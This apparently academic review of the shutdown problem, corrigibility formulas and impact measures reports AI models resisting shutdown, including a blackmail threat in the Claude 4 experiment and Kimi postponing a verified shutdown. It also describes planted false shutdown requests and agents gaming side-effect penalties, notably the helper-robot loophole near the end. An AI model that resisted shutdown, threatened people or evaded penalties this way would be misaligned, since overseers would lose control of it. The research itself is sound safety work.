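Thorstad restricts the problem openly and gives the restricted version its own name, so this is not monster-barring. The restriction also comes from the argument he is examining, because the difficulty of shutdown is evidence of existential risk only if shutdown is difficult in catastrophic circumstances. It would be less fair to treat his conclusion as applying to Thornley's original problem, since people also want to switch off agents that do less than catastrophic damage.

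Restricting the problem to catastrophic circumstances leaves a gap even in the argument about existential risk, because an agent could copy itself to another server on an ordinary day, long before anyone has cause for alarm. If that day does not count as a catastrophic circumstance, the narrower problem omits a step that could make every later shutdown request useless. If it does count, because catastrophe eventually follows, then catastrophic circumstances can look normal, and nobody will give the emphatic warning that Thorstad relies on.

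Thornley's model has a related gap. He requires that the agent not try to prevent a shutdown request, but the human in his model decides, before the agent acts, whether to make one. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that conceals its plans so that nobody asks it to stop, the behaviour that most worried Soares and colleagues.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and will be richer in both cases if he doesn't pay. The dodger forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best at each trajectory length ignores that it could run longer and collect more. On Thornley and colleagues' main example board, ordinary agents nearly always delay shutdown and take a coin worth 3. Neutral agents take a coin worth 3 or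 one worth 2 about equally often, for an average of 2.5. Thorstad notes that placing more valuable coins beyond the delay button can make the loss arbitrarily large.

The Usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But maximising the number of coins would require a preference for longer runs, which they were trying to avoid.

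Thornley had answered a similar objection in 2025. In a case he takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. You would be $10 better off not paying whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, but you should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than a windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life over a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

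This defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may still prefer that it run longer. In Thornley's own example, an agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and will make another $100 later if nobody shuts it down first. Theft raises the risk of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft $3, but theft pays $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley calls this a downside and replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. He and Thorstad agree that neutrality has a drawback, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

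### Resistance or confusion

Thorstad describes one experiment relevant to that question, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and intended to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The most detailed study he discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was instructed to put shutdown above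 any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened request, telling three models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that the task was harmless and that most of the resistance came from one model.

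Calling the resistance confusion could be monster-adjustment, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation made a testable prediction. If the models had been protecting themselves, learning that they were about to be wiped should have made them resist more, and it didn't. Confusion therefore looks like the correct diagnosis for those models and that task. It would become monster-adjustment if people explained every remaining refusal by saying the instructions must have been unclear. "Clear" would then mean whatever produces compliance, which is a Definition P. The practical problem also remains, because people who need to stop a machine quickly may not phrase the order well.

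A newer experiment separates doubt about whether a shutdown request is genuine from other reasons for carrying on. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave the models a way to check that a request carried a trusted operator's signature. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on two sets of benchmark tasks, and 1.4% of the time on a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

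The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In another test, they planted false requests in files or query results that the models read as they worked. The models should ignore these requests. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher rate.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
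|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of most models' apparent resistance disappeared once they could check who was asking. The results for planted false requests show that some of the caution was sensible. Gemini rarely refused a genuine request, but it also complied with most of the false ones. A test that counts every refusal as resistance would give a high score to a model that anyone can switch off.

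Doubt does not explain all the failures, however. In the developer conversations, 61% came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Some of these may be an artefact of the scoring, since in 18.5% of all failures in those conversations the model agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing. In others, the model put its work first. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

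Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons may not be the real ones. If Kimi's stated reason was real, it preferred a finished task to an interrupted one, and was neither confused about the request nor trying to preserve itself. Thornley's theorem requires no stronger motive. But failures after a confirmed signature made up less than 1% of all the tests in each setting, so the models nearly always behaved more like Thorstad's dog. None of the tasks involved a catastrophe, and none of the models had POST training, so the experiment cannot show how either man's proposed agent would behave when the stakes are high.

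## A definition of corrigibility withdrawn by its author

Researchers working on the shutdown problem tackle one part of corrigibility and hope to add the others later. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, compares this to making an animal by growing its organs separately and stitching them together. In *0. CAST* (2024), which introduces a series of posts on "Corrigibility as Singular Target", he argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only fundamental goal. Obedience, honesty and willingness to be shut down would follow from the single aim of keeping a designated person, the principal, in charge. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the aim as empowering such people "to guide, correct, and control" the system.

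Harms published a formula for this aim on 9 June 2024. In a later post, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, he announced that an agent maximising the formula would have an incentive to ruin the world. *0. CAST* dates that post to 19 November 2025.

### Measuring a person's power

Harms's idea was that people have power to the extent that their actions bring about what they value. He wrote it as a difference between two averages:

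power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the environment, including the AI's behaviour, and v is a value system that gives every outcome a score. A second value system, v′, supplies the comparison. Harms draws both at random from a fixed distribution Q, which favours simple value systems. The two averages work as follows:

- **The request term, E[v(d)].** The person's real values are v′, but she acts as someone with values v would, as if by mistake. The outcome is d.
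- **The baseline term, E[v(d′)].** Her real values are v′ and she acts on them. The outcome is d′.

Both outcomes are scored by v, so the difference is how much better the world becomes, by the standards of v, when somebody's action is a request for v rather than for something else.

The request term includes an imaginary mistake so that actions count. Harms's example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If the orders came from someone with random tastes, her meals would be worth 13.3, the average of the three dishes, so her power over her diet is about 31. Perfect servants would raise it to about 57. If the servants ignored her orders and worked out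 her favourite from her body language, they would bring the same dish whatever she said. The two terms would then be equal and her power would be zero, even though she ate pizza every night. Her power would also be zero if an AI made her order pizza regardless of her tastes.

Q is fixed for a similar reason. If the formula used the values people are actually likely to have, an AI could often increase their power by making their values more random.

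The full measure of corrigibility is the increase in power compared with the AI doing nothing, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. This number measures how closely the principal's values resemble those she would have had if the AI had done nothing, which discourages brainwashing. Harms called it crude because it would also discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her.

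In a one-step version of the shutdown problem, the formula seemed to work. The agent would help the principal express her wishes, wait for her instruction, and shut down if she asked. With many steps, the agent might refuse to shut down, because later versions of the principal could want a working AI. Harms listed this and other faults in 2024, called the formalism "assuredly wrong", and advised against making it central to any training process.

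### Why obedience seemed to win

Harms later simplified the formula to show where he had gone wrong. Suppose that every action reveals exactly which values it expresses, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Its policy is then a function f with two inputs, the person's real values and the values her action expresses:

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

In the request term, the action expresses v, so the AI can score well by doing as it is told. In the baseline term, the AI sees only v′, which carries no information about v, so Harms thought it could do little to lower that term. Disobeying would also risk lowering the request term. He concluded that the best policy was to obey the action, and that the AI would do just as well if it could not see the principal's values.

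### The counterexample

The example has two equally likely value systems. Under each, the world scores 1 if the values are satisfied, 0 if they are not, and −10 if the world is ruined. An obedient policy always satisfies the values that the action expresses. A rival policy obeys when those values differ from the real ones, but ruins the world when they match. The table shows the request term minus the baseline term for each policy.

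| | Obedient policy | Policy that ruins the world on a match |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ are different | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the baseline term, the person always acts on her real values, so the rival policy always ruins the world there. The formula subtracts that term, which turns the ruin into a gain. In the request term, the rival policy ruins the world only when v and v′ are the same, and then the two disasters cancel out. The rival policy therefore scores higher when the disaster is worse. If ruin counted as −100, it would score 50.5.

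The matching case is also the normal one outside the formula, because real people mostly act on their own values. Harms introduced the mismatch that triggers obedience in order to define power. A principal who presses the shutdown button because she wants the AI to stop is acting on her values, so the AI ruins the world. If she pressed it by accident, the AI would shut down. The safeguard against brainwashing doesn't help, because the AI can do all this without changing her values.

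Harms was right that the AI cannot tell what v is in the baseline term. But his argument also assumed, without stating it, that the AI must know v to bring about an outcome that scores badly under it. The AI can do this without knowing v, by choosing an outcome that almost any value system would score as terrible. He suggested that the AI might make itself incorrigible, turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage, and even torture people.

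### How Harms found the error

Harms found the flaw 17 months after the formula became public, while working through a toy problem at the request of another researcher, who uses the name Towards_Keeperhood. Harms wrote that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the flaw. He said that few people had scrutinised the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had checked it seriously.

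Even interested readers could miss the counterexample. In an exchange that appears to date from early November 2025, one reader asked why the AI would not manipulate the principal into giving orders that were easy to carry out. Harms replied with the pizza case, and the reader decided that the single-step version looked fine, although the counterexample needs only a single step. Another reader, who reviewed the series favourably, admitted not having paid much attention to the formalism.

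### Two repairs

Deleting the baseline term and maximising E[v(d)] alone fixes the example, since obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy −4.5. But it also removes the baseline's purpose, which was to give no credit for good outcomes that the person's action did nothing to produce. Suppose her words convey her values correctly only 80% of the time, and some compromise would score 0.9 under either value system. Without the baseline, obeying her scores 0.8, while ignoring her and choosing the compromise scores 0.9. Under the original formula, the compromise would have scored 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Harms had in mind a more alarming case, in which most value systems would benefit from an AI that accumulates power and the principal's instructions are ambiguous, so the AI might accumulate power until she clarifies them.

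His other repair keeps the baseline but draws a third value system, v*, to represent the person's real values there. Her action and her values are no more likely to match in the baseline than in the request term. This also defeats the counterexample, since obedience still scores 0.5 and the ruinous policy drops to 0.25. Harms objected that the formula was more complicated, still had a minus sign in front of human values, and did not seem to capture what power means.

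The minus sign is a real problem. Suppose the AI can satisfy either value system in a way that is ruinous by the other's standards. If it always gives people what they ask for in this way, the request term is 1 and the baseline averages (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, so the score is 5.5 again. Harms had nearly identified this problem in 2024, when he remarked that the formula rewarded making each value system's ideal world bad by the standards of the others. He called the observation "somewhat worrying" and said the baseline term needed more thought.

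A second reviewer of the series, who had looked at the formalism, proposed further repairs and wanted someone to test them. One, meant to stop the AI from ruining the universe, seems to amount to subtracting only half of the baseline. This works with two value systems, where obedience scores 0.75 and the ruinous policy 0.5, but with three equally likely value systems the ruinous policy scores higher, at 2.33 compared with 0.83 for obedience.

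Harms adopted neither of his own repairs. He abandoned the formalism, keeping it only as a cautionary tale, and added warnings to the original posts.

### Keeping the aim

In Lakatos's terms, Harms surrendered, but he gave up only the definition. He did not claim that "power" had always meant something else, or that a ruined world was outside the formula's scope. He still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target for anyone who insists on building a very powerful AI, though he would prefer that nobody build one yet.

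The counterexample gives him no reason to abandon that aim. It counts against the formula because we can see, without a definition, that an AI that ruins the world is not corrigible. The formula was also never his reason for wanting corrigible AI. But he had argued that corrigibility is a simple concept, and in 2024 he wrote that one could "straightforwardly" turn his intuition into a mathematical measure. He no longer has a short formula that works, which would have been good evidence that the concept is simple.

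Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, argued about simplicity, among other things, in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a podcast published five days before the retraction. Harms said he did not know how to define corrigibility mathematically, but he expected training to find it more easily than human values because it is simpler. Gillen replied that this helps only if the training process has the same notion of simplicity as Harms. Harms answered that the comparison is relative, and that he would do far worse at moral philosophy than he had at describing corrigibility.

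Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a good target, because it would let designers make a mistake and survive, but he doubted that they could achieve it by finding and fixing one flaw after another. Harms, who had read Gillen's notes, explained the difficulty by comparing AI development with engineering. Engineers who hear an engine grinding usually understand engines well enough to find the cause, but developers who see an AI misbehave may add training examples until the behaviour disappears, without knowing whether they have fixed the problem or hidden it. If they have hidden it, they may find out only after deployment, when it could be too late.

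Harms had often described corrigibility as having a "basin of attraction", a metaphor he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An almost corrigible AI would report its own flaws, so its developers could correct them and move it closer to full corrigibility, like a ball rolling downhill. By the time of the debate, Gillen had persuaded him that the metaphor was misleading, because developers have to make each correction themselves and a small change to an AI's parameters can cause a large change in its behaviour. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. *Serious Flaws in CAST* conceded this point along with the formula, and added that without a better theory of how minds work, developers would soon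 run out of visible flaws to correct. Harms therefore gave up much of his account of how to reach corrigibility, as well as his definition of it.

An aim without a definition is also hard to refute. When the podcast's host asked whether a corrigible AI would protect its principal, Harms said it would save her from an oncoming car but would not lock her in a tower for safety, because that would not be corrigible. His answer is sensible but rests on his intuition. If his intuition decided every case, "corrigible" could become a Definition P. He has suggested asking many people and AI systems what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations, to see whether they agree. Disagreement could count against him. According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, there had been essentially no empirical work on his proposal. It is reasonable to keep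 studying the aim, but whether it is a single coherent property is still an open question.

### A measure without a baseline

Harms has not published a replacement, but his co-author Ram Potham has worked on a related measure. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by how many possible goals she could achieve:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

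The sum runs over all her possible goals. C(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Someone who can choose any one of eight goals and be sure of achieving it immediately has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The exponent, which Heitzig and Potham argue is naturally 2, makes two certain options worth more than two options that each have a 50% chance of success.

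Harms's counterexample does not apply to this measure. The AI forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it cannot check whether a person's actions match them. The measure also subtracts nothing, so ruining the world only reduces the number of goals a person can achieve. Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas partly from axioms, such as the requirement that adding an unreachable goal leave a person's power unchanged. The axioms limit the choice of formula but do not prove that maximising it is safe. To support its safety, Heitzig and Potham analyse simplified situations and argue that the AI would follow orders and accept correction. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper. The AI also relies on a model of how people behave when pursuing a given goal, so it could make the kind of mistake Carey described, in which an error in the model leads it to overrule the people it serves.

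Harms wanted an AI that empowers its principal, but Heitzig and Potham want one that empowers everybody, especially those with the least power. In a simple version of their rule, the combined power of several people is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is each person's power in bits. Two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, it falls to about −0.02. An AI that maximises this quantity therefore has a reason to resist an order that would shift power from one person to the other, even if the order comes from its owner. Harms had warned that corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse. Such resistance might be a useful protection, but it conflicts with his aim of leaving these decisions to the principal.

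## Impact measures

Designers who cannot list everything an AI should leave alone might instead limit how much it changes its environment. A cleaning robot with such a limit would avoid breaking vases even if nobody had told it to. An impact measure is a penalty that grows with the changes an agent makes, and the agent subtracts it from the reward for its task. Soares and colleagues argued that a capable agent will look for ways around any penalty, and much of the work on impact measures has consisted of finding those ways in advance.

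### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the reward for the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact is penalized. A powerful AI whose only goal was to filter spam might shut down the internet. With the penalty, it should filter a few more messages and do nothing else.

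Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world in which it is switched on (X) with the world in which it is not (¬X). They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that ¬X is a real possibility. They compare probabilities rather than actual outcomes because every action has some consequences. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter may swing a close election, but if nobody could have predicted which way, the breakfast should not count as high impact.

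In one version, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", the designers choose an enormous number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all of them, then

R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| over all combinations V

The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these variables, but the formula does not ensure a large penalty for disturbing them. Suppose that a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and that the AI steers the world into a different million, again equally likely. None of the futures that are now possible could have happened without the AI, yet R is only one in a million. Adding up the differences in probability instead of taking the largest would fix this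 case, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula.

Armstrong and Levinstein were also unsure how to get useful work out of such an AI. Designers could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something, but one small step might take it from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also worried that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, and called this a patch. Patching, they wrote, ends only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe". They were raising against their own method the same objection that is made to Beta's exception-barring. Armstrong wrote in 2020 that his early measures had worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to be of any use.

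### Three baselines

Later researchers compared states of the world directly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates two choices in the design of every impact measure. The *baseline* is the state the designer compares with the actual one, and the *deviation measure* is the distance between them. The paper tests combinations of the two in gridworlds.

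The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The starting-state baseline implicitly assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

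The second baseline removes that assumption. It is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own results like this is called *offsetting*.

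*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a revision of their paper. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

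This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact after that step. When it breaks later, doing nothing at that later step would also have left it broken, so the agent is never penalized for the damage. Both groups therefore added inaction rollouts. A model predicts the outcomes of taking the action and of doing nothing, assuming the agent stays idle afterward in both cases, and the penalty compares the two predictions.

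So far the responses resemble those of Lakatos's teacher. Each counterexample exposed an assumption in the baseline, and the researchers changed that part of the design. Krakovna and colleagues disclaimed "a complete solution to the side effects problem" and supplied a counterexample to their own preferred baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

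### Two ways to measure deviation

An obvious deviation measure is *unreachability*, or how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty under this measure, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

*Relative reachability* looks at all states instead of one. Write x for the current state, b for the baseline state, and R(x; s) for how easily the agent can reach state s from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The deviation is

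d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a box blocks the way in a world of ten states, all of them reachable from the baseline. Pushing the box to the right leaves eight reachable, and pushing it into a corner leaves three. If the baseline state is among those lost in both cases, unreachability is 1 either way. Relative reachability is 0.2 for the first push and 0.7 for the second, so the agent has a reason to avoid the corner.

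*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as it could. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

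Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and λ is 1. Breaking a machine changes these values to 4 and 6, for a penalty of 6/16 = 0.375. Taking control of the rest of the factory changes them to 10 and 12, for the same penalty. Relative reachability counts only losses, and a version of AUP that did the same would not penalize the second action. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that expects to be switched off gains abilities by preventing the shutdown.

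Random goals can be informative because the ability to achieve one goal tends to come with the ability to achieve others. For example, broken equipment hinders most goals one might have for a factory, including the goal the designers should have specified. The evidence for this adequacy claim is experimental. The theorem in *Conservative Agency* proves only that a standard learning algorithm settles on stable values when it uses this reward.

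### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase rescued | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
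| Starting state | Attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction from the start | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting and counting losses only | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Attainable utility | Yes | At best sometimes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
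| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first "Yes" is accidental, because the agent cannot return to the starting state in the Sushi world whatever it does, so its penalty is always at the maximum and does not affect its choices. The researchers also chose a separate penalty weight for each world, the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences. Their results show that a suitable weight exists in these worlds, and a designer who already knew which side effects to look for could find it.

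Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time and tested the variants, along with relative reachability and an ordinary agent, in five gridworlds. They introduced the gridworld with the off switch and took the other four from earlier work. A tick means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off switch working | Does not offset | Does not interfere |
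|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP without rollouts | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction from the start | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, counting losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Ordinary agent | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The off-switch example shows why rollouts matter. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, so staying on forever has a value of 250. Disabling the switch changes this value by 250 compared with being shut down. Turner and colleagues calculate that the one-step comparison yields a penalty of only 1. By their own description it should be 0, because an agent that does nothing at the first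 step can still disable the switch at the second. With a rollout, the idle agent stays idle and is shut down, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues found that the starting-state baseline kept agents from disabling the switch, but the AUP agent with the same baseline disabled it. The penalty weight λ may explain the difference, since the AUP agent did not disable the switch either when λ was above 1, and the reported comparison used 0.67.

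### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns that are not part of the reward. *SafeLife 1.0* noted that relative reachability and AUP needed more work before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

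Six months later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary reward function. They let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

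| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are good evidence that the abilities needed for different goals are linked, since the auxiliary function had nothing to do with green cells. A cruder penalty for changing any cell from its starting value did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. In those tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, as the starting-state baseline assumes. In the last task, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

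The main comparison tested agents on their training boards. As λ increased, the AUP agent first became more cautious and then stopped moving.

### Back to the second baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a counterexample to stepwise inaction with rollouts. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs a penalty. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open incurs no further penalty, and the agent goes to the shop without closing it. Under AUP, closing the door would incur a second penalty, because saving the vase changes what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing.

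If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is intact in it, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to this baseline, which stepwise inaction had replaced. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own, but in this case people would want it to do so.

They combined this baseline with a new argument that side effects should be penalised because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent earns extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, and the extra reward is the average over many possible tasks.

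On its own, this reward leads the agent to interfere. Suppose the world will move from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent stops it, and cannot move back. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that the future task is to reach state 0 and state 1. The agent gains by stopping the change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99 and equal probabilities, this condition is 0.5 > 0.005.

The repair adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. The first agent gets credit for a future task only when both have completed it. If the first agent needs 2 steps and the idle agent needs 5, the credit is γ⁵, so the first agent gains nothing from being better placed than the idle one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing does, and they state this restriction explicitly. Unlike the convergence theorem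 for AUP, their result rules out a specific kind of misbehaviour.

In the four gridworlds small enough for exact calculation, the agent caused no interference and no side effects. A neural-network approximation was less reliable, causing about one side effect per episode in the largest world, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

None of those worlds contained a vase for the agent to rescue from a belt. In deterministic environments, the new reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start. That combination had failed the belt test when used with discounting, so the old counterexample should still apply.

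Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, report that Krakovna's answer was to allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. They object that the rewards could outweigh later side effects, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved. They suggest distinguishing the consequences of the goal, such as the vase being safe, from steps on the way to it, such as opening the door. The agent would be allowed to undo only the steps. To apply this distinction, designers would need a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal.

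### Whether doing nothing is harmless

Krakovna and colleagues openly practice exception-barring in their 2020 paper by putting the choice of baseline policy outside its scope. They also argue that a bad outcome from the default course of action need not count against the agent, because the agent did not cause it. This is reasonable if a robot comes across a vase that is already falling. It is less convincing in Lindner and colleagues' example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Starting the comparison earlier does not help if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Saying that an idle agent at the wheel did not cause the crash would be monster-adjustment.

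Lindner and colleagues also doubt that the size of a change indicates how harmful it is. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces 1 kg of poison, and another produces 5 kg of oxygen for the same output. The AI chooses the poison. Increasing the penalty eventually makes it idle the plant, but never makes it choose the harmless reaction. AUP can take values into account through its auxiliary functions, but then the designers have to specify those values, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

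### The helper

Armstrong's counterexample from early 2020 concerns the deviation measure more than the baseline. In *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, he describes an agent that has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, which represent great power because a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The agent is penalised for moving towards or away from a teleporter, because either move changes how soon it could reach the red button. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent zigzags along the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

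The agent can do better by building a helper:

1. It assembles a second robot from materials within reach, staying two moves from a teleporter throughout. Its own fastest route to the red button does not change, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper before activating it, so that at no point does it have a powerful machine awaiting its orders.
3. It activates the helper and does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline now compares doing nothing with doing nothing, and the penalty is zero at every step.
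4. The helper walks into a teleporter and goes straight to the blue button.

The argument also works without teleporters. Q_i(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that, after taking action a, *the agent itself* will pursue auxiliary goal i. So the agent programs the helper to dismantle itself if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to do whatever best serves the main task. In the calculation, the agent always starts pursuing i, so the helper always dismantles itself and Q_i(s, build) equals Q_i(s, ∅). In the factory example, the two values stay at 10 and 6, and the penalty is zero. In reality, the agent never pursues those goals, so the helper keeps working on the main task without restriction.

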